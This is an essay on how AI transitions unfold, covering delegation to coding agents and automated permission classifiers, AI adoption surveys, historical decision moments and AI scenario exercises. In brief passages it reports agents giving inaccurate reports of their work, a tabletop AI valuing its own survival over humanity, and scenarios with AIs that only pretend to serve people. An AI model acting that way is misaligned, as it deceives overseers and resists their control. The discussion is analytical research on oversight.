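In November, Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen and discussed AI. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. After an earlier summit in September, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

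Bessent's version resembles one of the limits that Anthropic lost its military business for defending nine months earlier. It is also very easy to satisfy, since people were involved in the strike on Minab, and an officer who approves a target every 86 seconds is involved in each decision. A useful agreement would have to specify what a person must see and do before approving a strike.

A promise from Xi could ease the worry about machine-speed adversaries that Bob Work described, but only if Americans could verify it. Inspectors can count chips in a data centre, but the same targeting software can run with or without a person's approval, so the other side might learn that approval had been dropped only once a war had begun. In the repeated game between two blocs, if a breach stays hidden for ten years, the threat of retaliation deters only leaders who value next year's gains at more than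 93 per cent of this year's. Targeting logs would be good evidence, but neither country is likely to show them to the other. Even within the US, about two dozen senators were still asking the Pentagon in July for its findings on Minab.

Even if both sides kept a treaty, some of the pressure would remain. The commanders who bypassed the warnings were in a hurry to strike Iran, and no promise from China would have slowed them down. Trump could address that problem without Xi, for instance by forbidding strikes on fixed targets until someone has checked them against a recent image. The delay would have mattered little in Minab, since the United States and Israel chose the day the war began and the target was a building.

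## Everyday delegation to AI at work

About half of American employees now use AI at work at least a few times a year. According to selection accounts, competition drives small delegations like theirs, which will add up to a large loss of human control. Surveys from 2026 show that AI use is spreading steadily, but they contain much less evidence that competition is the reason.

### Who uses AI, and how much

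Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses. Its question about AI has changed twice, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about use in "producing goods or services", so a company that used AI just for its accounts could truthfully answer no. It then began asking whether the business had used AI "in any of its business functions" over the previous two weeks. In October 2026, because of a presidential order, it replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and explained that this was the new name for AI.

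The first change, to a broader question, makes growth look faster than it was. Under the old question, about 10 per cent of businesses used AI in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied, 2026) lists every result since. Under the broader question, use rose from 17.3 per cent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026. The new name made little difference, with results of 24.2 and then 25.0 per cent. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 28.2 per cent of businesses told the Bureau they would be using AI within six months, so another 3 per cent or so expect to start soon.

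From November to October, the odds that a business uses AI grew by about 13 per cent a quarter. At that pace, 95 per cent of businesses would be using AI in about eight years.

About 41 per cent of companies with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 21 per cent of those with five to nine. This is partly because a company with many departments is more likely to have at least one that uses it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 18 per cent of firms used AI and that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Most of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions.

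Gallup instead surveys employees, and counts as a user anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. In August 2026, 53 per cent of employees met that definition, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, while 32 per cent used AI at least a few times a week and 16 per cent used it daily. A year earlier the three figures were 45, 23 and 10 per cent, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, so daily use grew fastest in relative terms. In May, 14 per cent of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

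Other surveys give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), 69 per cent of firms in four countries actively used AI, according to nearly 6,000 senior executives. The executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* attributes such gaps between surveys mostly to differences in measurement.

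AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. Programmers there have given up much of the typing, but they may or may not still decide what to build and check every line.

### From a suggestion to an unattended job

Delegation can deepen even if the number of users stays the same. Suppose a programmer at the pump company fixes faults in the stock-control software. At first, an AI suggests a line of code and the programmer decides whether to use it. Later, an AI agent edits the files itself and asks permission before each command. The requests are nearly always harmless, so the programmer starts approving them out of habit and eventually tells the agent to stop asking. In the end, the programmer describes a fault, goes to lunch, and comes back to a repaired program and a list of passed tests.

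Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* places most software engineering a little short of that last stage. Programmers hand over a limited task with a clear goal and stay close enough to interrupt. They increasingly rely on evidence the agent produces, such as test results and screenshots, instead of checking the work themselves. Inaccurate reporting by an agent is therefore more dangerous than it was when people read the code, and it was one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

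Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work it does between one user message and the next), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

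These two trends are compatible. Users who approve every command can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they seldom need to interrupt, while users who have stopped approving commands can step in only after the agent has started. More interruptions therefore don't necessarily mean closer supervision, and experienced users still let about 91 per cent of turns run uninterrupted.

Experience may not have caused all of the change, either. Claude Code asked for approval by default, and some users may have wanted it to act more independently from the start but taken a while to change the settings. People who disliked working with agents may also have quit before they gained much experience.

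In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping also rose, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more independence than people gave them.

Later figures, published with Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, show that users started 25 per cent of interactive sessions with permission requests switched off. About 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off these requests or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Users approved 97 per cent of the requests they received.

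An approval rate that high can still leave room for supervision. If an agent makes 40 requests in a session and the user has an independent 0.03 probability of refusing each one, the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.97^40, or about 70 per cent. The refusals protect the user only if they block the dangerous requests. As with the targeting logs, the best check would be to insert some harmful requests and count how many people refuse them.

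Anthropic has since made *auto mode* the default for most subscribers. In this mode, a separate automated classifier checks whether an action is safe enough to run without asking the user. Anthropic says tests by its own staff and by outsiders suggest that this is safer than the way people typically handle permission requests. Auto mode adds a check for users who had switched the requests off, but it replaces human judgement with the classifier's decision for the minority who read each request carefully.

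Anthropic changed how many people delegate by changing one setting. But the choice probably fails the replacement test, because another company in Anthropic's position would have had the same reasons to make the change. Most users had already stopped at least some of the requests, and Osmani describes a similar automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's competing product.

### Are companies that use AI pulling ahead?

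If competition were eliminating companies that hold back from using AI, many of them would have to be closing. The share of companies using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent between November 2025 and October 2026. If no company had started using AI in those eleven months and no new companies had appeared, 36 per cent of the companies without AI would have had to close to produce that rise. Closures on that scale plainly did not happen.

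New companies could account for some of the rise, because Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more. But if new companies had replaced a tenth of existing ones, regardless of whether those used AI, nine in ten of the new companies would have had to use AI to explain the whole increase. Only about 23 per cent of companies with one to four employees do. Most of the growth must therefore have come from existing companies where somebody decided to start using AI.

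The benefits so far also look too small to drive competitors out of business. Nine in ten executives surveyed in *Firm Data on AI* reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the previous three years. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey from August 2026 in which 37 per cent of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. The share of high performers, which credit AI with at least 5 per cent of operating profit and call its impact significant, also stayed flat at about 6 per cent. This suggests that the flat overall share is not hiding growing gains among the same companies.

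Flat profits don't rule out strong competition. If every pump maker uses AI to buy parts more cheaply and passes the saving on to its customers, none of them earns more, but a company that refused to use AI would still lose orders. But this can't explain the answers about productivity, because lower prices don't reduce how much work each employee gets done.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years. A fairly generous assumption is that a gain of this size lets companies with AI grow 7 per cent more than the rest every three years. By the market-share calculation used for the Production Web, they would then need about 260 years to go from 5 to 95 per cent of the market. Some companies may gain far more than the average. Still, if AI spread only through the elimination of companies without it, it would spread much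 more slowly than the Census Bureau has recorded.

These surveys mostly record what executives believe AI has done for their own companies. They can also overstate AI's benefits. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms use AI more, but this may be because those firms had the money and skilled staff to adopt it early. A better test would be to follow similar companies with and without AI for several years and compare their sales and closures.

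Software vendors may already be losing business. About a third of the respondents in McKinsey's survey said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI agents. The vendors are losing these sales to their own customers, so adopting AI may not win the sales back.

### Buying ahead of the results

The evidence fits anticipation better than elimination, because companies are spending money on AI before they see much return. Most of McKinsey's respondents planned to increase their investment in AI, even though about a fifth said its running costs had already limited their use of it. In 2025, 32 per cent expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but only about half that share later reported a reduction. The share expecting a reduction in the coming year has still risen to 39 per cent.

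Job losses have so far been modest. In a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of businesses reported that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Lichtenberg reports that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 announced job cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. These counts leave out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. But most companies probably still employ people who could take back the work given to AI, unlike the pump company three years after it signed its contract.

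It is harder to show that executives adopt AI because they fear their rivals, because an executive who expects AI to save money would buy it even without competitors. The companion test would help here. If fear of rivals drives adoption, companies in crowded markets should adopt AI faster than similar companies in sheltered ones. Health care and social assistance offers a rough hint. Many of its providers are non-profits or receive fixed payments, so they compete less on price, yet the sector's use of AI has been slightly above the national average since the broader question began. Doctors' heavy paperwork may be enough to explain this.

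Imitation probably plays a part too. Use in autumn 2026 was 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier, so some must have started using AI without planning to. They may have copied a competitor, or found that AI had improved or had been added to software they already used. In a study of earlier forecasts covered by TechInformed, actual use first fell short of expectations, then exceeded them, and roughly matched them by late 2025. The study suggested that businesses might be learning to judge where AI is useful. Such learning doesn't require pressure from rivals.

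Individual managers also affect how much their teams use AI. Gallup found that employees who strongly agree that their manager supports the use of AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it a few times a week or more. Managers may be most supportive where AI is most useful, so the figure could overstate their influence. If they have even some of that influence, a different manager would change how much a team delegates, but hardly any single manager could change how much the whole economy delegates.

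### Why organisations may be slower than the technology

The contrast between what AI can do and what companies have gained from it is central to the view Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) present in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of that transformation. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*.

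Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulations and safety risks. They ask whether computer simulations or different rules could make trials quicker. They criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove such obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them.

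McKinsey's survey gives their view some support. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but far fewer saw any effect on profit. An employee who drafts a contract in an hour instead of a day saves the company little if the contract then waits two weeks for a lawyer. High-performing companies were more likely to have redesigned the whole process instead of adding AI to the old one.

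If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a single committee vote like the one in *AI 2027* is less likely to settle the future, because later governments could reverse it while hospitals, courts and companies were still reorganising. Some important decisions would also move from the AI companies to others, such as the regulators who decide how to test drugs.

Their view challenges the timing in selection accounts more than the mechanism. Slow approval processes hold back every competitor, but the first company to drop them gains an advantage. Competition could then favour organisations with the fewest steps that need a person, which is how the Production Web begins. New companies may reach that point sooner because they have no old procedures to replace. It would therefore be more informative to track whether start-ups built around AI take customers from older firms than to count how many older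 firms have bought AI.

AI research could be an exception to the slow pace, because labs can use a new model immediately, without retraining hospital staff or changing a law. Claude Code's users, many of them programmers, now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, about thirteen times as long as the executives spend with AI. Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected research papers by leading agents. If agents learn to do open-ended research well, a few people at AI companies could face the choices in *AI 2027* while most other businesses are still reorganising.

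## Historical comparisons: leaders who died in office, Meiji Japan and the atomic bomb

Most choices about AI are too recent for anyone to know their long-run effects, but there are historical cases whose outcomes are known. In some of them, the person in charge was replaced by chance, which comes close to running the replacement test in practice.

### When leaders die in office

Comparing a country's growth under two leaders does not show that the leaders caused the difference. Voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are rarer when the economy is growing, so growth also affects who is in charge. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has nothing to do with the economy.

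Jones and Olken's data covered 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded the 28 who were assassinated, since a failing economy might provoke an assassination. They had usable growth figures for 57 of the other 77, including Mao Zedong and Harold Holt, an Australian prime minister who drowned while skin-diving. For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and after, excluding the year of the death.

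Average growth would differ before and after a leader's death even if leaders made no difference. If growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation σ, the difference between two *T*-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/*T*. In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points. With *T* = 5, the variance is 14.4 and the standard deviation is about 3.8 points. A country could easily grow four points faster after a leader's death by chance, so even a striking case is weak evidence that the leader mattered. Mozambique's economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4 per cent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986, but he died during a civil war, which could also have affected growth.

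Across all 57 deaths, the variance was 31 per cent larger than the 14.4 that luck would produce. Let θ be the standard deviation of leaders' effects on annual growth. Replacing one leader with an unrelated one adds 2θ² to the variance, so 2θ² is about 0.31 × 14.4, or 4.5, and θ is about 1.5. A leader who is one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to growth each year. After ten years, the country is about 16 per cent richer than it would have been under an average leader. Growth was as likely to fall as to rise after a death, since some successors were better and others worse.

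The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Luck alone would produce a result this strong about 6 per cent of the time according to one statistical test, and 2 per cent according to another. When Jones and Olken moved the comparison five years earlier, before any of the deaths, they found nothing unusual. When they left out the first two years after each death, in case the handover itself had disrupted the economy, the effect was weaker and only one of the two tests still gave it much support.

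The effect came mainly from autocracies. Among 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation increase in leader quality raised annual growth by 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Autocrats who ruled without political parties had the largest effect, though there were only nine of them. This fits the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals matter more where institutions are too weak to restrain them.

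The result for democracies has another possible explanation. If a party replaces a dead prime minister with someone much like him, growth will stay the same even if prime ministers have a lot of influence.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, checked the result with a method that uses every leader, including those who lost elections or retired. They measured how closely changes in growth matched changes of leader. They then shuffled the order of each country's leaders, keeping the length of each term the same, and measured the match again. The real order matched growth more closely than all but three of 1,000 shuffled orders. They also estimated an effect of about 1.5 points and found little effect in democracies.

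That last point is still disputed. Berry and Fowler report that William Easterly and Steven Pennings found that leaders' contributions to growth vary at least as much in democracies as in autocracies. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings also found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect. So leaders may matter in general, even though economists can seldom identify which ones did.

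Berry and Fowler applied their method to the chief executives of nearly 600 large American companies. Of nine measures, including cash flow and return on assets, only cash holdings varied with the chief executive by more than luck would explain. The same method found large effects for sports coaches, so it can detect leaders who matter. It may have found little effect for chief executives because boards pick similar people. The test also averages over many ordinary years, so it would miss a chief executive whose one unusual act was to cancel a dangerous product.

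In a 2009 paper, Jones and Olken compared successful assassination attempts with failed ones. Small accidents often determine whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded there. Of 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, 59 killed their target. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt on one failed. Successful assassinations also made small conflicts more intense, and some evidence suggested that they shortened large wars. The earlier study had found no effect on conflict, but wars are rare, so it may have had too few cases to detect one.

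These results are good evidence that leaders sometimes matter, but much weaker evidence about the long-run course of a technology. A bad leader can delay a country's electrification by a decade while engineers elsewhere keep improving generators, and the next leader can make up much of the lost growth. A change of political system tends to last longer, so the assassination results come closer to identifying decision moments than the growth results do.

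### Japan after the American warships

For more than two centuries, Japan's rulers kept out most foreign visitors and trade. American warships arrived in 1853 to demand access to Japanese ports, and Western powers soon imposed unequal treaties. In 1868, samurai from a few powerful domains overthrew the shogun, the country's military ruler, in the name of the young Emperor Meiji. The new government's leaders were mostly samurai. Within ten years, they had replaced the domains with prefectures under central control, introduced conscription and a national land tax, and ended the payments on which samurai families lived.

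Dafoe calls the idea that competition forces societies towards whatever makes them strong *military-economic adaptationism*. In a 2015 paper on technological determinism, he applied it to institutions as well as technologies. Societies may adopt either even when their leaders dislike the result, because they risk losing trade, territory or independence if they refuse. Dafoe treats this as a special case of a broader theory, in which many kinds of selection affect which technologies and social arrangements spread. Where rivals are weak or far away, a ruling class can reject a useful weapon to protect its own position.

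The theory has limits, which Dafoe calls scope conditions. The most important is the scale of analysis. Competition may explain why nearly every surviving great power had a conscript army or something equally strong by 1900, but not why a particular government chose one rifle over another. The theory also requires intense competition. Before 1853, with peace at home and few foreigners arriving, Japan's rulers could do without a modern navy. They changed policy within a few years of losing that protection.

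Different leaders would probably not have preserved the old Japan. Satsuma and Choshu, the domains that led the revolt, had been centres of hostility to foreigners, but they turned to buying Western weapons after Western ships shelled both in 1863 and 1864. The shogun's government was also buying them and had hired French officers to train its troops. If the shogun had won the civil war, the domains and the samurai might have kept more of their privileges for a while, but Japan would still have been arming itself in the Western style.

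China is the obvious difficulty for this argument. It had lost a war to Britain by 1842, well before Perry's ships reached Japan, yet its comparable economic reforms came about three decades after Japan's. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng think geopolitics was decisive, because foreign threats gave small states a clear reason to centralise but created conflicting demands on a state as large as China. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, put more weight on what the ruling elites believed. The first explanation fits adaptationism, because it attributes the difference to the pressures each country faced. The second gives people more influence over the outcome, since an elite that misreads its situation can resist pressure for a long time.

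It can also survive for a long time. The Qing dynasty lasted until 1912, seventy years after that war ended. Competition harmed China's rulers severely but took decades to remove them, as it does with large states today.

Competition doesn't necessarily modernise a whole society. *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* (Hariri and Wingender, 2024) compares how far countries lagged behind the leaders in weapons and in economic development. In every region except Western Europe, most countries were considerably more advanced in weapons than in economic development. A government can import rifles without building schools or sharing power, and can then use the rifles against its own people. Adaptationism therefore seems safer as a claim about the things that win wars directly than as a claim about everything that tends to accompany them in the West.

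Besides buying guns, Japan's government worked to make technical knowledge available in Japanese, and Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein link this effort to the country's unusual industrial success. Growth did not shift towards industries that could use this knowledge until Japanese readers had about as much of it as Germans had in 1870. The effort matters because, as Milner and Solstad point out, states overwhelmingly use technology invented abroad, and differences in how intensively they use it account for much of the gap between rich and poor countries. Foreign threats gave Japan's leaders a reason to catch up, but someone still had to come up with the policy of translating technical manuals.

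Meiji Japan's leaders had the most freedom over what kind of strong state to build. They modelled the navy on Britain's and the army first on France's and then on Prussia's. In 1873 they split over whether to invade Korea, and the opponents won. In 1881 one of the leaders, Okuma Shigenobu, called for a British-style parliament within two years. His rivals forced him out, and Ito Hirobumi drafted a constitution on Prussian lines instead. That constitution made the army and navy answer to the emperor rather than the cabinet, which helped officers in the 1930s act without the civilian government's consent.

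Competition did not require that arrangement, since Britain had the world's strongest navy and kept it under parliamentary control. The dispute of 1881 is therefore a better candidate for a decision moment than the revolution of 1868. Japan would very probably have had a modern army either way, but a different outcome in 1881 might have put that army under the control of ministers.

### How much was left for Truman to decide

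Franklin Roosevelt's death from a stroke on April 12, 1945 is on Jones and Olken's list, but it came too early for their growth figures. Harry Truman, who had known nothing about the atomic bomb until he took office, became president less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

In the usual account, Truman weighed the bomb against an invasion of Japan that would have killed a great many Americans, and chose the bomb. The blog post *Truman Wasn't the Decider* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025) traces this story largely to a 1947 Harper's Magazine article by Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war and so was defending his own conduct. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, gave Stimson several drafts to work from.

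The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes from the documents that Truman did not make the decision to drop the bombs. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Most Awful Responsibility and American Experience Bombshell* (2026), which reviews his book on Truman, explains that the project began out of fear of a German bomb, and that those involved assumed the United States would use the weapon in the war and held meetings about how to use it. Truman may also have misunderstood the targets, since he wrote in his diary on July 25 that the bomb would hit soldiers and sailors, "not women and children".

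The order of the same day supports much of this. General Thomas Handy, not Truman, signed it. It directed the air force to drop the first bomb as soon as the weather allowed after about August 3, and more as they became ready. Commanders therefore needed no new approval for a second attack. They brought it forward by two days because the forecast was bad, and the crew flew on to Nagasaki when they could not see their first target, Kokura. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The atomic bombing of Nagasaki* relays Wellerstein's view that this attack resulted from bureaucratic inertia, with Truman almost completely out of the loop.

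Truman approved a landing on Kyushu, Japan's southernmost main island, on June 18, and the military kept preparing for it while the bombs fell, so he did not choose the bomb instead of an invasion either.

The Common Reader's *Who decided to drop the bomb* takes a middle position, which seems the most sensible. The decision was formally Truman's, and the military would have obeyed if he had said no, but he would have had to stop something already under way. Groves later described Truman's part as non-interference. An officer who approves strikes prepared by software is in a similar situation.

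Gar Alperovitz gives Truman a much more active role. He argues that Japan was already practically defeated, and that Truman and Stimson used the bombs to restrain the Soviet Union. Arms Control Wonk's *The Least Abhorrent Choice* (2010) disputes this, but accepts that both men must have thought about the postwar world. Alperovitz and Wellerstein both reject the story in Harper's, Alperovitz because he thinks Truman had a hidden motive for his decision, and Wellerstein because he thinks Truman hardly made a decision.

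Hiroshima probably fails the replacement test, because another president would likely have used the bomb too. In September 1944, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that, after careful thought, they might use it against Japan. James Byrnes, a leading contender for the vice-presidency that year, became Truman's secretary of state and favoured using the bomb without warning. Henry Wallace, whom Truman replaced as vice-president, is harder to predict, but he too would have inherited a nearly finished weapon during a war.

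Competitive pressure doesn't fully explain the bombing either. The project's original purpose was to build a bomb before Germany did, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had already left after learning that the Germans were not close to a bomb, but the others carried on. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, though nobody feared a Japanese bomb. By then the factories were running, the crews had trained and the government had spent about two billion dollars. The project resembled one of Critch's robust processes, except that it kept going after its competitor had dropped out.

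Two other choices look more like decision moments. Several countries had research programmes on atomic weapons, but only the United States moved to full-scale production during the war, after Roosevelt approved it in 1942. A president who thought the project too speculative could have kept it small, and the war would have ended without an atomic bomb. Other countries would probably still have built one eventually, so Roosevelt's choice had more effect on when nuclear weapons were built and who had them first than on whether they exist.

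The second choice came on August 10, 1945, the day after Nagasaki, when Truman ordered that nobody drop another bomb without his express approval. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, he went on to define much of today's American system of nuclear command. A different president could easily have left the bombs with the generals, who controlled every other weapon, and commanders might then have used them in Korea five years later. Nobody can know, but Truman's order went against the military's plans, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima had followed them.

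### Recognising a critical juncture

*The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007), a political science paper, defines a *critical juncture* as a fairly short period in which economic, cultural, ideological and organisational constraints on political action become much looser. Powerful people then have more plausible options, and their choices can have much larger consequences. Afterwards, the institutions they created reinforce themselves, and changing course becomes difficult. The standard illustration of this *path dependence* is the QWERTY keyboard, which stayed in use because typists had learned it and manufacturers kept supplying it.

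A period can be critical for one outcome and not for another. In August 1945 the United States had no settled rule about who controlled atomic bombs, so a few words from the president could create one. The same period was much less critical, if at all, for the bombs' first use, because the country already had a list of targets, trained crews and a standing order to attack.

Capoccia and Kelemen complain that scholars often use the term "critical juncture" casually. Some treat a juncture as a convenient starting point for their story, and others explain its outcome by earlier conditions, which leaves the people involved nothing to decide. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend reconstructing events step by step and asking what would have followed if the main actors had taken another option that was really open to them. For Japan in 1881, that means asking whether Okuma had enough allies to get his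 parliament.

Unlike historians, anyone who wants to influence a juncture has to notice it in time. Hogan and Doyle (2007), in *The Importance of Ideas*, observed that existing methods identified junctures only in retrospect, and tried to add a predictive element. They look at whether a crisis has discredited the prevailing ideas and whether influential people are uniting behind a replacement. Without an agreed replacement, the old policy is likely to return after the crisis.

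Another possible sign that constraints have loosened is that companies or governments under similar pressure start making different choices. But some of them may instead be about to lose. The pump makers also made quite different choices in the first year of AI purchasing, and five of the slower ones later closed. Different choices are better evidence of looser constraints if those making them can stay in business, or in office, for several years.

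Forecasts could make the idea more exact. Before a vote, forecasters could estimate the probability of some long-run outcome if the vote passes and if it fails. If the two estimates differ by *d* and the vote has probability *p* of passing, the overall forecast should move by 2*p*(1 − *p*)*d* on average when the result comes in. For example, the outcome might have a 50 per cent chance if the vote passes and a 10 per cent chance if it fails, so that *d* is 40 percentage points. If the vote is equally likely to pass or fail, the forecast will move by 20 points. If the vote has only a 2 per cent chance of passing, the forecast will move by about 1.6 points on average, even though the stakes are the same.

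A critical juncture needs both a large *d* and a *p* well away from 0 and 1. Forecasts of events decades ahead are unreliable, so differences of a few points deserve little trust. The method can still distinguish a vote that people merely find dramatic from one whose result they cannot predict and expect to matter. It also helps to ask when the choice will become hard to reverse. The pump company's choice became hard to reverse in the year its purchasing staff left, not on the day the chief executive signed.

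Some scientists on the bomb project recognized the stakes before the bomb was used. In June 1945, a group in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off a nuclear arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. They thought *d* was very large. But the officials and scientists advising Stimson rejected a demonstration, and *p* stayed close to zero.

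## Why scenario writers and readers prefer decision moments

Historians can judge whether a past choice was open by reading what the people involved wrote at the time. Forecasters have no such records of the AI transition, so many ask people to act it out. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. These exercises produce many decisions but have almost no way to show competitive selection, which may partly explain why so many scenarios depend on a vote, a treaty or an invasion.

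### Seats, turns and moves

A Montreal group's listing for an *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* describes a format designed by the AI Futures Project. The story begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Participants play the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. Each turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, settles disputed actions and rolls dice when the result is uncertain.

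In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Adler describes a session with a dozen people, one of whom played the entire AI safety ecosystem. Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity.

In an older exercise, Intelligence Rising, two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can invent freely, and decides which AI research to pursue. No team knows the others' choices until the facilitator resolves all the moves at once. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) review 43 of these games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*.

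RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND ran four times, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing the President's senior national security advisers. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States. In the second, set about a week later, the advisers learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. RAND wrote this plot in advance, so the exercise can show what advisers would recommend, but not whether their advice would change the long-run outcome.

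All three formats turn large groups into single characters. Thousands of companies might respond to AI in thousands of ways, but a participant who plays "the public" can make only one choice at a time, so there are no competing responses to select among. The published rules of Intelligence Rising include no step in which a failing company closes and newcomers copy the winner. The limit of two policy actions per turn also encourages teams to choose dramatic actions, such as nationalising a company, over routine ones, such as letting an AI order pump parts.

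The exercises also cover too little time for slow selection to become noticeable. An *AI 2027* session lasts three to four hours, which allows six to eight turns, or between six months and two years of simulated time. In the slow case calculated for the Production Web, the delegating companies' market share would grow only from 5 to about 7 per cent in two years, so even a facilitator who tracked the market carefully would have almost nothing to report.

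Some designers do include markets. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes The Endgame, an exercise for about 40 players with venture capital among its roles. This lets investors influence the story, but it also represents the market as people who can make deals. In a real market, investors may put money into the fastest-growing company without any of them deciding that it should win.

Exercises are better at showing anticipation, because a team can race for fear of what another team might do. In Intelligence Rising, the technology companies usually ended up racing, and they often assured governments that they cared about safety while giving it low priority internally. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that information and lobbying would not be enough to change how AI develops, and that changing the incentives was crucial. They had run a game made up of decisions and came away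 thinking largely about pressures. Their conclusion is suggestive rather than strong evidence, because they also designed the game and had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions.

### Where the endings divide

Writers who don't rely on exercises still have to decide where their stories branch. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five scenarios with two endings each. CFG's *The future of AI* does not name a turning point for each pair, so the table gives the first important difference between the endings.

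| Scenario | What separates the outcomes | Kind of turning point |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 or to slow down | Choice by ten people |
| *AI 2040* | The US and China act to delay superintelligence | Choice by two governments |
| CFG: Plateau | A giant training run disappoints or succeeds | Technical result |
| CFG: Big AI | After the US restricts open models, Europe builds a competitive one or remains dependent | Policy and commercial success |
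| CFG: Diplomacy | Researchers solve alignment or fall behind | Technical result |
| CFG: Arms race | China invades Taiwan or blockades it | Choice by China's president |
| CFG: Take-off | AI systems serve people or only pretend to | Technical result |
| Production Web | Nothing, since every version ends in extinction | None |

Three of CFG's five scenarios depend mainly on how the technology turns out, which nobody in them can simply choose. Scenario writers are therefore less fond of decision moments than *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* suggest. In each branching scenario, competitive pressure is much the same in both endings. Before the endings divide in CFG's Take-off scenario, for example, companies automate their own research because they expect competitors to do so.

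When a story has two endings, only something that changes between them can explain why they differ. If competition is equally strong in both, it will look like background, even if it caused most of what happened. Readers would notice its effect only if the writer added a third ending with the same people and weaker competition. Adding that ending is the companion to the replacement test.

CFG's method shows how a scenario project can leave out everyday delegation before anyone starts writing. CFG began with 25 factors chosen for their "decision relevance", meaning they could affect major choices about policy, investment or research. It narrowed these to nine, such as whether AI automates AI research and whether a binding international agreement exists. Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 (2⁹) combinations. The researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to decisions,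 and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

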